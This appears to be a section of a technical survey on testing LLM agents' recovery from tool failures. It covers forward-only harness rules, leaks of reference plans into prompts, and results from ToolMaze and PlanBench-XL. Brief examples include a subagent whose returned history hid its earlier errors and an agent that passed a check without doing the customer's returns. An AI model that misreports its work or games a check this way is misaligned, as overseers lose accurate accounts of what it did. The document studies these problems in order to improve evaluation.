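The most direct way to measure how much leakage raises the score would be to interrupt agents with the same failure and show the remaining steps to only some of them. A brief literature search found no such experiment.

*Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It studies models that repair part of a failed plan and keep the rest. In one version, the model that carried out the plan uses the run's history to decide which part needs repair. In another, a judge with access to a reference plan chooses the part and explains what is wrong with it. Comparing the two could show how much it helps to know where the error lies. But the repairing model does not receive the remaining reference steps themselves, and in the interactive tests each repaired plan starts again from the task's initial state, so the agent never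 has to deal with the effects of what it did before the failure.

A suitable experiment would let the agent run normally until it meets the failure, such as the error from the booking tool. The harness would then copy the environment several times and continue the run separately in each copy. The copies would have the same history and error message, and differ only in what the harness adds next.

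| Added after the error | What the success rate would measure |
|---|---|
| nothing | unaided recovery, $r$ |
| steps that complete the task from this point | the inflated score, $S$ |
| the rest of the original plan, now outdated | recovery despite a misleading plan |
| subgoals written from the request alone | recovery with a plan that leaks nothing |

The difference between the first two rates would show how much leakage inflates the score. The last condition would show how much of that inflation comes from having any plan at all in the prompt. The outdated plan would show whether the agent can reject steps that no longer work, which matters because a model may follow a bad plan as closely as a good one.

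Each copy would have to run several times. If an agent recovers 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, two runs with identical prompts will have different outcomes in 42% of cases. Even if whatever the harness added to the second run had no effect, it would appear to help in half of those cases and hurt in the other half.

The working steps would also have to start from the agent's actual situation. An agent that had chosen the wrong flight before the booking error would need steps to correct that choice, which the recorded solution would not contain. In small games like those in *LUMINA*, a program could calculate the right steps from any position. In a larger environment, someone would have to write the steps for each run, or the experiment could include only runs that were still on a correct path when the failure occurred. Limiting the runs would take less work, but it would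 leave out the agents' own earlier mistakes.

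## How a forward-only harness works and how to test it

An experiment like this needs a harness that leaks no future information before the booking error and adds only what the evaluator intends after it. Forward-only execution is a set of rules for building such a harness. Most of the rules are already in use somewhere, but each prevents a different leak, so a harness that follows only some of them can still leak.

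### The loop

Three programs share the work and run separately, so that nothing within the agent's reach has to contain the reference plan.

| Program | What it holds | What it sends out |
|---|---|---|
| loop | request, tool descriptions, history | prompts to the model, calls to the tool server |
| tool server | the environment and the fault schedule | one result per call |
| grader | the reference plan and the scoring key | nothing until the run is over |

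The tool server needs information about which tools will fail, because it produces the errors. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues place an engine between the agent and the simulated tools. The engine compares each call with the task's fault rules. It returns a prepared response if a rule matches and otherwise passes the call on. If a task has interchangeable routes, the engine applies the fault to whichever tool the agent tries first and leaves the alternatives working. Under that rule, if an agent in the flight task skipped the booking tool and tried the reservation tool first, the reservation tool would fail instead, so knowing about the booking tool's fault in advance would help it little.

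The loop itself is short. $B$ is the largest number of replies the agent may give.

```
 1  reset the environment
 2  history = empty
 3  repeat at most B times:
 4      prompt = instructions + tool descriptions + request + history
 5      reply = one sample from the model, given the prompt
 6      if the reply contains no tool call, leave the loop
 7      kept = the reply, cut off after its first tool call
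 8      observation = the tool server's result for that call
 9      add kept and observation to the end of the history
10  grade the final state and answer, once
```

| Lines | Rule | Leak it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | each run starts fresh | notes and results from earlier attempts |
| 3 | one budget for all tasks | a step count that reveals the detour |
| 4 | the prompt has four fixed parts | plans, subgoals, progress reports, warnings only in disrupted runs |
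| 5 | one reply per step | using the scoring key to choose among replies |
| 6 | the agent decides when it is done | runs that end at the moment of success |
| 7, 9 | the history holds the agent's own calls | correct past steps from the reference plan |
| 8 | results follow from the environment's state | tools that answer only the expected call |
| 9 | the harness never removes a step | retries triggered by a wrong result |
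| 10 | grading comes last | verdicts during the run |

The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) runs a similar cycle but also checks whether the conversation has grown too long. Its system prompt includes a memory that persists across sessions. In a forward-only test, this memory would have to start empty, because the agent could otherwise read notes from an earlier attempt and learn which tool is about to fail.

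In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents reconstruct web applications, the harness removes the oldest complete turns when a run exceeds the model's input limit, but keeps the instructions, the agent's first turn and the recent turns. It never separates a tool call from its result. This leaks no future information because the choice of what to remove depends only on age and length. By contrast, the compact prompts in Nie and colleagues' experiments depended on the correct next step.

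The harness should write the history instead of asking the model for a summary. In *Harness as a Language* (2026), a main agent gave tasks to subagents, some of which reported their own histories. One subagent had to mark email threads as read and succeeded after four errors. The history it returned covered only its last turn, when no unread threads were left, so a reader would have concluded there had been nothing to mark.

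### The flight task in the loop

In the disrupted flight task, the agent's first three replies find a flight, convert the price and check the budget. Suppose its fourth reply contains three calls: book the flight, add a calendar entry and email the colleague. The harness discards the last two calls and sends only the booking to the tool server, which returns error 410.

The fifth prompt contains four calls and four results, the last of which is the error. The agent then reserves a seat, pays, adds the calendar entry and sends the email, one reply at a time. Its ninth reply contains no call, which ends the run. The grader checks for one paid seat, one calendar entry and one email only after the run ends. If the agent had stopped after paying, the harness would have graded the unfinished task without prompting the agent for another call.

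The budget should leave room for mistakes. In *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the longest reference plan had 15 calls, yet raising the limit from 15 replies to 25 increased success for all six models tested. Further increases made little difference.

### What the agent may still do

Forward-only execution restricts the harness and leaves the agent free to plan. The agent may write a plan before a call, and the plan stays in the history because the harness removes only the part of the reply that follows the call. The agent may also revise the plan, retry a failed tool call, check one result against another, or correct a mistake.

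Only the agent may correct a wrong booking, by cancelling it and booking again. The history keeps both bookings, the cancellation and any fee.

Retries should also be the agent's decision. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* includes a comparison with a harness that sent every call twice and returned only the second result. The second call helped with faults that disappeared after one call, but the harness repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. Sending every call twice also hides brief faults from the agent, so it can't react to them.

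Some harnesses change how a failure appears in the history. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail. It compares keeping the ordinary transcript with deleting the failed step, replacing the failed call with a description, or preventing the model from writing the same call again. These changes leak no future information, because they depend only on a failure that has already happened. But deleting the step would make a test of replanning invalid, because after the booking error the agent would see three successful calls and no sign that the booking tool was gone.

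### Replies with several calls

Models differ in how many tool calls they put in a reply. According to *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to write one, while GPT-4o could write several. The harness needs a fixed rule for replies with several calls, and any rule will affect some models more than others.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| run one call and discard the rest | the agent sees each result before its next call runs | more replies |
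| run a batch of independent calls | fewer replies | the harness must judge independence |
| reject the whole reply | nothing runs by accident | a habit of format costs the agent a turn |

Running one call per reply is the safest choice for replanning. If the harness had run all three calls in the flight agent's fourth reply, it would have put an unbooked flight in the calendar and told the colleague about it. The test would then measure how well the agent cleans up after acting too soon, though this would not be leakage, because the agent chose those calls using only past information.

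A batch of calls is reasonable when no call needs another's result or changes something another call uses. Otani and colleagues note that some agents issue independent calls together, even though they otherwise plan one step at a time. The harness could allow only batches of read-only calls, such as looking up two exchange rates. It must not use the reference plan to judge whether calls are independent, because the agent could then learn about the plan from the harness's decisions.

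Rejecting the reply means returning an error and asking for a single call. This keeps the record simple but may penalise a model for how it writes calls. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with text that contains a small error, such as a stray comma. A strict program counts the text as a failed call, while a more tolerant one repairs it and continues.

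A harness can also reject one call and run the rest. In an example from *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), a model replies with two calls, and the first names an unknown tool. The harness rejects the first call, runs the second, and shows the model the rejection and the result in the order of the calls. Each carries the identifier of its call, so the model can tell which one ran.

ToolMaze's loop ran only the first call in each reply but stored the whole reply. In the flight task, the next prompt would have shown calls for a booking, a calendar entry and an email, but a result only for the booking. A model could easily conclude that the other two were done and stop too early.

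*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* reported and repaired the fault in November 2026. It applied the repair to every method it compared, then deleted and reran all affected runs. If Zhu and colleagues' published scores came from the same loop, the fault may have lowered them, mainly for models that often write several calls at once.

The extra calls came from the model itself, so this was a false history, not a leaked reference plan. Forward-only execution therefore also requires a true history, because a harness can mislead the agent without leaking future information.

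A reply can also contain calls that the model drafted and then rejected. Many models write out their reasoning in a marked block before they answer, and they may draft calls there. For example, an agent might draft a booking for the nine o'clock flight, find that it arrives too late and choose the seven o'clock flight instead. The evaluation sandbox in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* runs only calls that come after the reasoning block. A harness that runs the first call it finds needs the same rule. Otherwise, it will book the nine o'clock flight and cut off the reply before the call for the seven o'clock flight.

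### A reference run beside the test

*LiveMCP-101* shows that a benchmark can use a reference plan throughout a test without giving it to the agent. Its 101 tasks use live services, so the correct answers may change from day to day. In one task, the agent must find the five most recently opened issues in a software project, and a stored answer would soon be out of date.

Yin and colleagues therefore run two agents at the same time. A reference agent, GPT-4.1, receives the plan and follows it exactly to produce an up-to-date answer. The tested agent receives only the request, general instructions and between 76 and 125 tools, many of them irrelevant to the task. It stops when it declares that it has finished or after 30 rounds. A judge model then compares the two answers and scores the tested agent's sequence of calls, which need not match the plan.

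The plan stays out of the tested agent's prompt, and the reference run does not trigger retries or decide when the test ends. The remaining risk is leakage through the environment. Many tasks require both agents to write a file with a given name, so if they shared a folder, the tested agent could copy the reference agent's finished file. Yin and colleagues do not describe separate folders for the two runs. Anyone who reuses the design should give each agent its own folder and check that neither can read the other's.

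### Comparing prompts from two futures

Some rules are easy to check from the log of a single run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) states each decision in a harness as an invariant, a statement that must hold in every run, so that developers can test it. One invariant for a forward-only harness is that every call in the history has exactly one result with the same identifier. Checking this would have caught the fault in ToolMaze's loop. Another invariant is that the stored log never loses an entry.

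Leakage is harder to see because a prompt that gives the number of steps, for example, can look harmless until someone compares it with the prompt for another version of the task. The most direct test is therefore to run the task twice, changing only something the agent should not yet know, and compare the prompts byte for byte.

The test can use a script instead of a real model. The script gives the same prepared replies in both runs, while the harness builds its prompts as usual and saves them. This costs almost nothing and removes chance differences in the model's output. Zhu, Sun and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently when different software runs it, and that one small difference can change the rest of a run.

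The table applies the test to a script that makes the six original flight calls.

| What the evaluator changes | Where the prompts must match |
|---|---|
| the booking tool fails at call 4 | steps 1 to 4 |
| the calendar tool fails at call 5 | steps 1 to 5 |
| the reference plan lists the budget check before the conversion | every step |
| the scoring key rejects the result instead of accepting it | every step, with the same number of steps |

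The prompts should differ immediately after a fault occurs. If they don't, either the fault didn't occur or the harness left it out of the prompt. Changing the scoring key tests whether the stopping rule depends on it. In Kher and colleagues' free runs, the grader's verdict ended the run, so runs with the original and changed keys could differ in length even if their prompts matched at every step both reached.

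The evaluator must fix the clock and the random numbers, or harmless details such as timestamps will cause mismatches. The real tools' replies must also stay the same between runs. ToolMaze's simulated tools suit this test well, because they take their results from fixed tables. Some also keep a simple record of the run, so once the agent schedules a meeting, that time no longer appears as free.

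This comparison tests for a version of noninterference, a computer security property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has the property if changing its secret inputs never changes what an unauthorised user can observe. Here the secrets are the fault schedule, the reference plan and the scoring key. The model is the unauthorised user, and its input is what it can observe.

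The forward-only condition is weaker than strict noninterference, because the agent has to see the booking error eventually. It lets a fault become visible only once the agent calls the tool, a deliberate release that security researchers call declassification. A mismatch proves that the harness leaks, but a match rules out leaks only for the futures and replies that the evaluator tried.

### Markers, files and score comparisons

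A quicker test is to plant a distinctive string, such as "plum-4471-kestrel", in the reference plan and search for it in everything the model receives. Planting different strings in the fault schedule and the scoring key would show where a leak came from. Searching for the real answers works less well, because a correct flight number will appear in the history of any agent that finds the flight.

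A marker detects only copied text. It would miss a paraphrased plan, a line reading "three of six steps correct" or a run that stops when the agent succeeds. It could also miss information that reaches the agent through a revised prompt. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), one model proposes changes to another agent's instructions between rounds. The first model sees evaluator results labeled "Never shown to the acting agent", but the acting agent sees the revised instructions. If a test reused the same scenario, those instructions could convey information from the results without copying their wording. Testing on scenarios that were not used to make the revisions avoids this.

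The evaluator should also use the agent's own tools to look for answers from inside its environment, by listing every readable file, searching for the markers and the reference calls, and checking logs, temporary folders and version histories. *ProgramDistill* keeps request logs and the paths of internal files out of the tools' replies. It saves earlier tool outputs in a folder, but only those the agent was allowed to see. AgentOrchBench, a benchmark introduced in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, restricts access more. Its agents can send requests to eight local services but have no file access, and the harness resets the services before each task.

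If a suspicious field turns up, the evaluator can run the agent with and without it and compare the scores. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a suitable design for this comparison. It varies planning information and identifies each run by its model, task, harness and repetition. It also counts false passes, in which a check accepts a wrong result, separately from real successes.

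*Harness-Zero* (2026) includes a deliberate leak as a control. A supervising agent reviews a weaker agent's calls and can replace them. In the control version, the supervisor can read the reference answer but is instructed never to reveal that it knows the answer. Even if it obeys, the answer may influence which calls it replaces, and therefore the weaker agent's history. Comparing scores with and without the supervisor's access to the answer can show the effect of this leak, which a search for copied text would miss.

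Such comparisons need many runs. If a field raises success from 40% to 45%, each condition needs about 780 tasks for the difference to be twice its standard error. Removing a field can also change more than the information in the prompt. In an earlier version of the experiment in *Feedback That Backfires*, the prompt included a sample dialogue with speaker labels. Models copied a label into their replies, more often under some harnesses than others, and the harness rejected those replies. Replacing a suspected field with neutral text in the same format is safer than deleting it. Even then, an unchanged score doesn't show that the field has no effect, since gains and losses can cancel out.

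### What an audit of scores finds

A harness without leaks can still produce wrong scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) compared official verdicts with those of three experts who read the full record of each run. The experts spent a total of 89 hours reviewing 496 runs.

| Benchmark | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 |
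| τ²-Bench Retail | 112 | 11 |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 |

The experts disagreed with 92 verdicts, or 18.5%. The faults were in the scoring rather than in leaked plans. In one case, an agent correctly reported that a customer's remaining flights cost $708, but the benchmark's expected answer was $1,628, which included flights the customer had asked to cancel. Another agent passed after transferring a customer to a human without making the returns the customer wanted, because the scoring rules required neither a database change nor a call to the returns tool.

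BFCL ended some runs before the agent could correct a mistake, so mistakes the agent might have repaired counted as failures. This fault matters especially for replanning. A forward-only harness needs to avoid it, as well as the opposite error of ending a run at the moment of success.

The audit provides little evidence of how common leakage is, because the experts judged whether each agent had completed its task, and an agent that copied a leaked plan would have completed it too. Finding leaks requires checking the prompts and files as well as the agent's actions. Harness Lab, the software Vaghasiya and colleagues built for the audit, could help because it stores the raw records and finds the first turn where two runs diverge.

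### What forward-only execution costs

Running one call at a time takes more computing than running calls in a batch. Suppose an agent has to look up 20 products, and each call and its result add 500 tokens (short pieces of text) to the history. With one call per reply, the model rereads the earlier results each time, for a total of about 105,000 tokens of history. With all 20 calls in one batch, it reads about 10,000. Storing processed text for reuse can reduce the computing, but the run still takes longer because the model has to write 21 replies instead of two.

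Forward-only tests also can't run steps in parallel, because the harness can't build the prompt for call 5 until call 4 has returned its result. With teacher forcing, an evaluator can test all eight flight calls at once, because the harness supplies a correct history for each step and those histories are known in advance.

Free runs also give noisier scores. Testing single steps in 100 eight-step tasks gives 800 decisions, while free runs of those tasks give 100 outcomes. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points with 800 independent decisions and 5 points with 100 outcomes. Decisions within one task are not fully independent, so the real difference is smaller. Agents also reach different situations once their calls differ, and an agent that fails early may never reach the disruption.

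Repeating the runs helps, but the number needed depends on the benchmark. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that much noise, a five-point difference between two versions would be twice its standard error only after about ten runs of each. Part of the variation comes from the scoring, because a language model writes new criteria for each task in every run. In *LiveMCP-101*, where the judge compares each answer with a current reference answer, Yin and colleagues found standard deviations of only one to two points over three runs.

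Forward-only execution also does not protect against memorised benchmarks. If a model saw the reference plans during training, it can repeat them even when no prompt contains future information. Comparing prompts would not reveal this, because the knowledge is in the model. Synthetic data helps until the benchmark becomes public, after which later models may train on it. The answers in AgentOrchBench, for example, are counts of how many of 400 synthetic records meet certain conditions, so a model could not have learned them from ordinary text. Fixed tables like ToolMaze's have the further weakness that they return the same results every time. Evaluators can generate new records and change where the failures occur for each round of testing, though this makes scores from different rounds harder to compare.

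## What replanning benchmarks reveal, when, and what they find

Test designers create a need for replanning by building in a disruption that makes the agent's first plan fail. They let the agent discover the disruption through a tool instead of announcing it. They also have to leave the agent a sensible response, such as taking another route or stopping and telling the user why.

The table compares five such designs. Two are familiar, the phone with its mobile service off in ToolSandbox and the broken-tool tasks in *Agent Planning Benchmark*. ToolMaze appears twice because its open and hidden faults reach the agent in different ways. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the last design, makes agents search a large library for their tools and replaces some of the useful ones with faulty copies.

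| Test | What changes | When the agent can notice | What the agent knows beforehand | Is the way out hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolMaze, open fault | a tool returns an error | at the first call to that tool | nothing, or that tools may fail | yes |
| ToolMaze, hidden fault | a tool returns a wrong value in the usual format | at the same call, if it checks the value | nothing, or that tools may fail | yes |
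| ToolSandbox | nothing, but a phone setting is wrong from the start | when a message fails to send | nothing | yes |
| *Agent Planning Benchmark* | an error replaces a recorded result | at once, because the history ends with the error | nothing | partly, because a ready-made substitute is on the tool list |
| PlanBench-XL | a search returns faulty copies of a useful tool | on reading a description or after a call | that a solution exists | yes |

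A disruption can also be a change in the task's circumstances. Zhu and colleagues describe STT-Arena (2026) as a test of replanning under disruptions in space and time. CostBench (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers as PlanBench-XL, tests whether agents find the cheapest plan and adapt when the environment changes. The condition for a leak-free harness applies to these tests too. If a museum changes its opening hours during a run, the agent should learn of the change when it next looks up the hours, or when a real museum would have sent a notice.

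### ToolMaze's tasks and faults

ToolMaze (Zhu et al., June 2026) has 400 base tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task has five versions, one without a fault and one for each of four kinds of fault, which gives 2,000 cases. The base tasks fall into four levels of 100, according to how many routes lead to the goal.

| Level | Routes to the goal | Average calls | Valid paths per task |
|---|---|---|---|
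| C1 | a single chain with no alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | one step has a substitute, which may be one tool or several smaller ones | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | one part of the task has two separate routes of several tools each | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | several such choices in the same task | 11.0 | 6 on average |

The flight task would belong to C2, because a reservation and a payment can replace the booking tool.

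The faults differ in two ways. An explicit fault produces an error message, while an implicit fault produces a normal-looking result with wrong content. A transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, while a permanent fault affects every call.

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Service Temporarily Unavailable": try again | "Tool Permanently Removed": find another route, or stop |
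| Implicit | a price of −$50, once: notice it and try again | a price of −$50, every time: notice it, then find another route, or stop |

A language model wrote the wrong results, following instructions to make errors that common sense or basic logic could detect without any outside check. Examples include a stock of minus five items, a confirmed booking without a booking number, and a stated total of ten above a list of two items. An agent that misses such easy errors would probably also miss a fare that is wrong by ten euros.

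Only permanent faults at C2, C3 and C4 test replanning in the usual sense. After a transient fault, the agent can retry the call and continue as before. After a permanent fault at C1, there is no other route, so the correct response is to stop and report the problem.

The fault applies to whichever alternative the agent tries first, so no agent can avoid it by luck. If it were tied to the booking tool, an agent that happened to reserve and pay from the start would never encounter the fault, and that agent's success would look like a recovery. At C4, the rule applies to each choice separately, so a single run can contain several faults.

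### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Besides task success, ToolMaze has two measures of recovery. The perturbation recovery rate covers only the runs in which the agent met the fault:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault and recovered}}{\text{runs in which the agent met the fault}}.$$

Recovering means retrying after a transient fault, taking another route after a permanent one, or stopping when no route is left. An agent that gets past the fault and then fails for another reason still counts as having recovered.

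The recovery cost measures wasted calls. Let $c$ be the number of calls the agent makes between the first faulty response and the end of the task, and $c^*$ the smallest number that would have been enough. For a run in which the agent met the fault, the cost is

$$C = 1 - \frac{c^*}{\max(c, c^*)}\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}].$$

The last factor is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a failed run always has a cost of 1. After the booking error in the flight task, four calls are enough to complete the task. An agent that first retries the booking tool twice needs six, so its cost is $1 - 4/6 \approx 0.33$.

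The published recovery cost averages all runs, counting those in which the agent never reached the fault as zero, which makes some weak agents look efficient. With implicit transient faults and the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both completed about 6% of tasks, but Qwen's average recovery cost was 0.66 and Claude's was 0.91. Since every failure after a fault is scored as 1, at least 28% of Qwen's runs must have failed without reaching the fault.

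The problem also affects ToolMaze's composite score, which is the average of task success, recovery rate and one minus the recovery cost. With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scores higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the composite (31.6 against 27.4), although it completed 22% of all tasks and Claude completed 33%. Averaging the cost only over runs that reached the fault would remove this distortion.

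### Explicit and implicit faults

The nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested recovered from explicit faults more often than from implicit ones, by an average of 37 percentage points. All the figures in this table come from runs with the failure-aware prompt, so the agents already knew that tools might return unexpected data.

| | Explicit | Implicit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% | 54 points |
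| Permanent | 38% | 18% | 21 points |

At least for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prompt does not cause the gap, which was about 38 points without the warning and 36 with it.

The first row mainly shows how often agents notice a fault. In both columns, a second call returns a good result, but when the fault is implicit, the agent has to realise that it needs to make one. The gap for permanent faults is smaller partly because agents struggle to recover even from explicit ones, so their performance has less room to fall.

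Recovering from an explicit permanent fault is evidently much easier when an agent can replace one step than when it must abandon a route of several tools for another. On C2 tasks, which require only the one-step replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt completed 81% of undisrupted tasks and 55% when a tool had permanently failed. On C3 tasks, which require the change of route, it completed 79% of undisrupted tasks but only 23% of disrupted ones.

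Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points in success on undisrupted tasks, but only 5 points in recovery rate. They conclude that recovery is a distinct ability that does not simply come with scale. They may be right, but the models come from several developers and differ in much besides size, and the recovery rate combines retrying, rerouting and stopping.

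The fault in ToolMaze's stored replies may have lowered some of these scores. The scores also come from models available in June 2026, and newer models may do considerably better.

### What an advance warning changes

Zhu and colleagues ran every model with both a standard prompt and the failure-aware one. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with the standard prompt (before the arrow) and the failure-aware prompt (after it).

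| Model | No fault, standard prompt | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Implicit transient | Implicit permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
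| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

Composite scores rose for all nine models. The largest gain was 20.8 points, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhu and colleagues report that the smallest was 1.5 points, but their published scores for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B imply a gain of only 1.0. Gains that small could be due to chance, because scores on the undisrupted tasks differed by up to 3.5 points between rounds, even though Zhu and colleagues say those tasks used the standard prompt in both.

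Gemini's success rate on implicit transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25% when it was advised to check results. The model could evidently recognise many of the wrong values but rarely looked for them unprompted. MiniMax M2.7 did not improve on the same faults, so the advice helps only an agent that can act on it.

For explicit permanent faults, much of the improvement came from tasks where the agent was supposed to give up. Only the failure-aware prompt includes the advice to stop and report when nothing works. Separating C1 from the other levels shows the effect.

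| Model | C1, no other route: standard → warned | C2 to C4, another route exists: standard → warned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% → 60% | 37% → 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5% → 39% | 45% → 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% → 21% | 34% → 46% |

Gemini improved on these faults only by stopping correctly more often, and it got no better at finding another route. Claude did get better at finding one, possibly because the prompt mentioned other combinations of tools.

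The advice to stop may also do harm. GPT-5.5's recovery rate after explicit permanent faults rose from about 19% to 86% at C1 but fell from 11% to 5% at C3. The fall is small enough to be chance, but it would also be expected if the agent had become too ready to give up.

Even with the warning in every run, the two prompts would measure different things. The standard prompt tests whether an agent checks its results and changes its plan without being told to. The failure-aware prompt tests whether the agent can follow advice, since it lists the kinds of error to look for and the acceptable responses. The 43.25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how Gemini would behave in a product whose prompt never mentions faulty data.

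### PlanBench-XL's blocked paths

PlanBench-XL introduces problems when the agent searches for a tool, whereas ToolMaze introduces them later, when the agent calls one. PlanBench-XL has 1,665 tools and 327 tasks about a shop's records, and the agent sees none of the tools at first. It can search by the information it has, the information it wants, or both, and each search returns up to 30 tools. The agent can then call one of them, search again, or give its answer. It has a limit of 100 turns.

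In one task, an accounting team knows only the number of a delivery attempt and wants to find the account that paid for the purchase. One solution goes from the delivery attempt to the shipment, the order, a return request, the review of that request, the refund, the payment authorisation, the payment attempt and finally the account. Every task needs at least five calls. The request does not list the steps, so the agent has to work out which records connect the starting information to the answer.

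The agent also can't skip a step by guessing. The database holds invented values, such as "acct_tok_4242" for the account, which the agent sees only when a call returns them. An answer counts only if the agent has also obtained the right type of information through a valid call. This makes PlanBench-XL much less vulnerable than ToolMaze to agents that infer the plan from the request or fill in missing values from general knowledge.

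Only 185 of the tools work properly. Another 925 are unreliable variants whose descriptions admit the defect, for example that the data may be out of date. The remaining 555 are replacements for use in the blocked version of the tasks. Before a blocked run, the harness chooses some useful tools and hides them. Whenever a search would have returned one of them, three replacements appear instead:

- a tool that looks the same but returns an error;
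- a tool that looks the same but returns an absurd value, such as a refund status of "tuna";
- a tool with a similar name that does something else, as its description makes clear.

At least one path to the answer always remains, and in a given setting every model faces the same blocked tools.

With no paths blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 77.1% of the tasks correctly, DeepSeek V4 Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to around 30% when about one path was left, and to 11.4% when the harness left only the longest path. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to 11.4% to weak replanning over long detours. Part of it may be due to length alone, because accuracy also declines on longer tasks when nothing is blocked. The agent may also never have considered the blocked shorter path, in which case it had no plan to revise. Tasks with a single long path and no faulty tools would help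 separate these explanations.

As in ToolMaze, hidden faults lowered accuracy the most. When Liu and colleagues used one kind of replacement at a time, absurd values lowered it more than errors or misleading tools did. Agents never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data, but when they received an absurd value, they used it in a later call 42% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B did so 75% of the time.

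When an agent in a failed run made a call that made no progress, it had usually already found a tool that would have advanced the task (78% of cases without blocking, 71% with blocking). Finding more tools would therefore not have prevented most of these calls. Agents tended to choose from their latest search results, although the useful tool had often appeared earlier.

### Leaks in PlanBench-XL

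The PlanBench-XL prompt tells the agent that a valid solution exists. This is true in every run, so it doesn't reveal which tools are blocked, but an agent in real use would have no such assurance. Because a solution always exists, giving up is always wrong in PlanBench-XL, while in ToolMaze it is sometimes the only right answer. The assurance had limited influence on GPT-5.4. Excluding format errors, 77% of its failures in runs without blocking ended with the model reporting that it could not determine the answer.

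A more serious problem is that the harness rejects any call that uses a value from an unreliable tool. A real payment service would look up an identifier regardless of where it came from and return whatever it found, which might be nothing or someone else's record. The rejection therefore hints that the earlier result was false, even if the message gives no reason. Such rejections made up about 2% of GPT-5.4's calls without blocking. Across models, they averaged 12% when the replacements returned absurd values, which is where the hint would be most useful.

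The harness also tracks which types of information the agent has obtained, and this can penalise a correct value. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Flash had to find the payment method for a purchase. It answered with the customer's default payment method, "pm_9001", which matched the expected answer, but the harness marked the run as wrong because the agent had not obtained a value of the type "payment method". The rule exists because a customer's default card need not be the one used for a particular order. The harness also applies it to tool calls. In another run, GPT-5.4 passed "pm_9001" to a tool that needs a payment method, and the harness rejected the call although a real tool would have accepted it. As in SLATE, the harness's reply depends on whether the agent took a route that the benchmark recognises.

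Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with a deliberate leak. When an agent gave a wrong final answer in a blocked task, the harness sent it a message that the answer seemed incorrect and asked it to continue, up to five times. They used this feedback only for analysis because it depends on the answer key. Most models gained less than five points and stayed far below the scores they got without blocking.

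This effect is much smaller than that of SLATE's retries, probably because SLATE's harness selects which call to replace, while an agent in PlanBench-XL learns only that it is wrong and has to find the mistake itself. In the inflation formula, a verdict alone seems to have a small $c$ when the hard part is finding another path.

### Naming the tools that could help

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026), a later study of ToolMaze's implicit faults, shows how much it helps an agent to know its alternatives. The study built a program that checks each tool result against rules learned from undisrupted runs of other tasks, for example that a price is positive or that a flight number matches the one in the call. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a notice with the broken rule and a list of tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the notice.

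The main test, published in August 2026, used 80 tasks from C3 and C4, each with one implicit fault, and four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. Agents completed 10.9% of the tasks without the notices and 28.1% with them, a gain of 17 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 23). A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 5 of 80 tasks without the notices and 20 with them. Both conditions used ToolMaze's failure-aware prompt, so the gain is in addition to any effect of its general warning.

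Letting the two DeepSeek models reason at length before acting did not make up for the lack of notices. Without notices, they completed 27 of 160 tasks with the longer reasoning and the same number without it.

Panthi and Abdelfattah then tested which part of the notice mattered. They attached a general caution to every tool result, good or bad, so the caution could not reveal where the fault was. One version also listed tools the agent could try. The table gives the results for two DeepSeek models on 57 tasks each.

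| Added to every result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| nothing | 29 of 114 |
| a caution | 30 of 114 |
| a caution and a list of tools to try | 43 of 114 |

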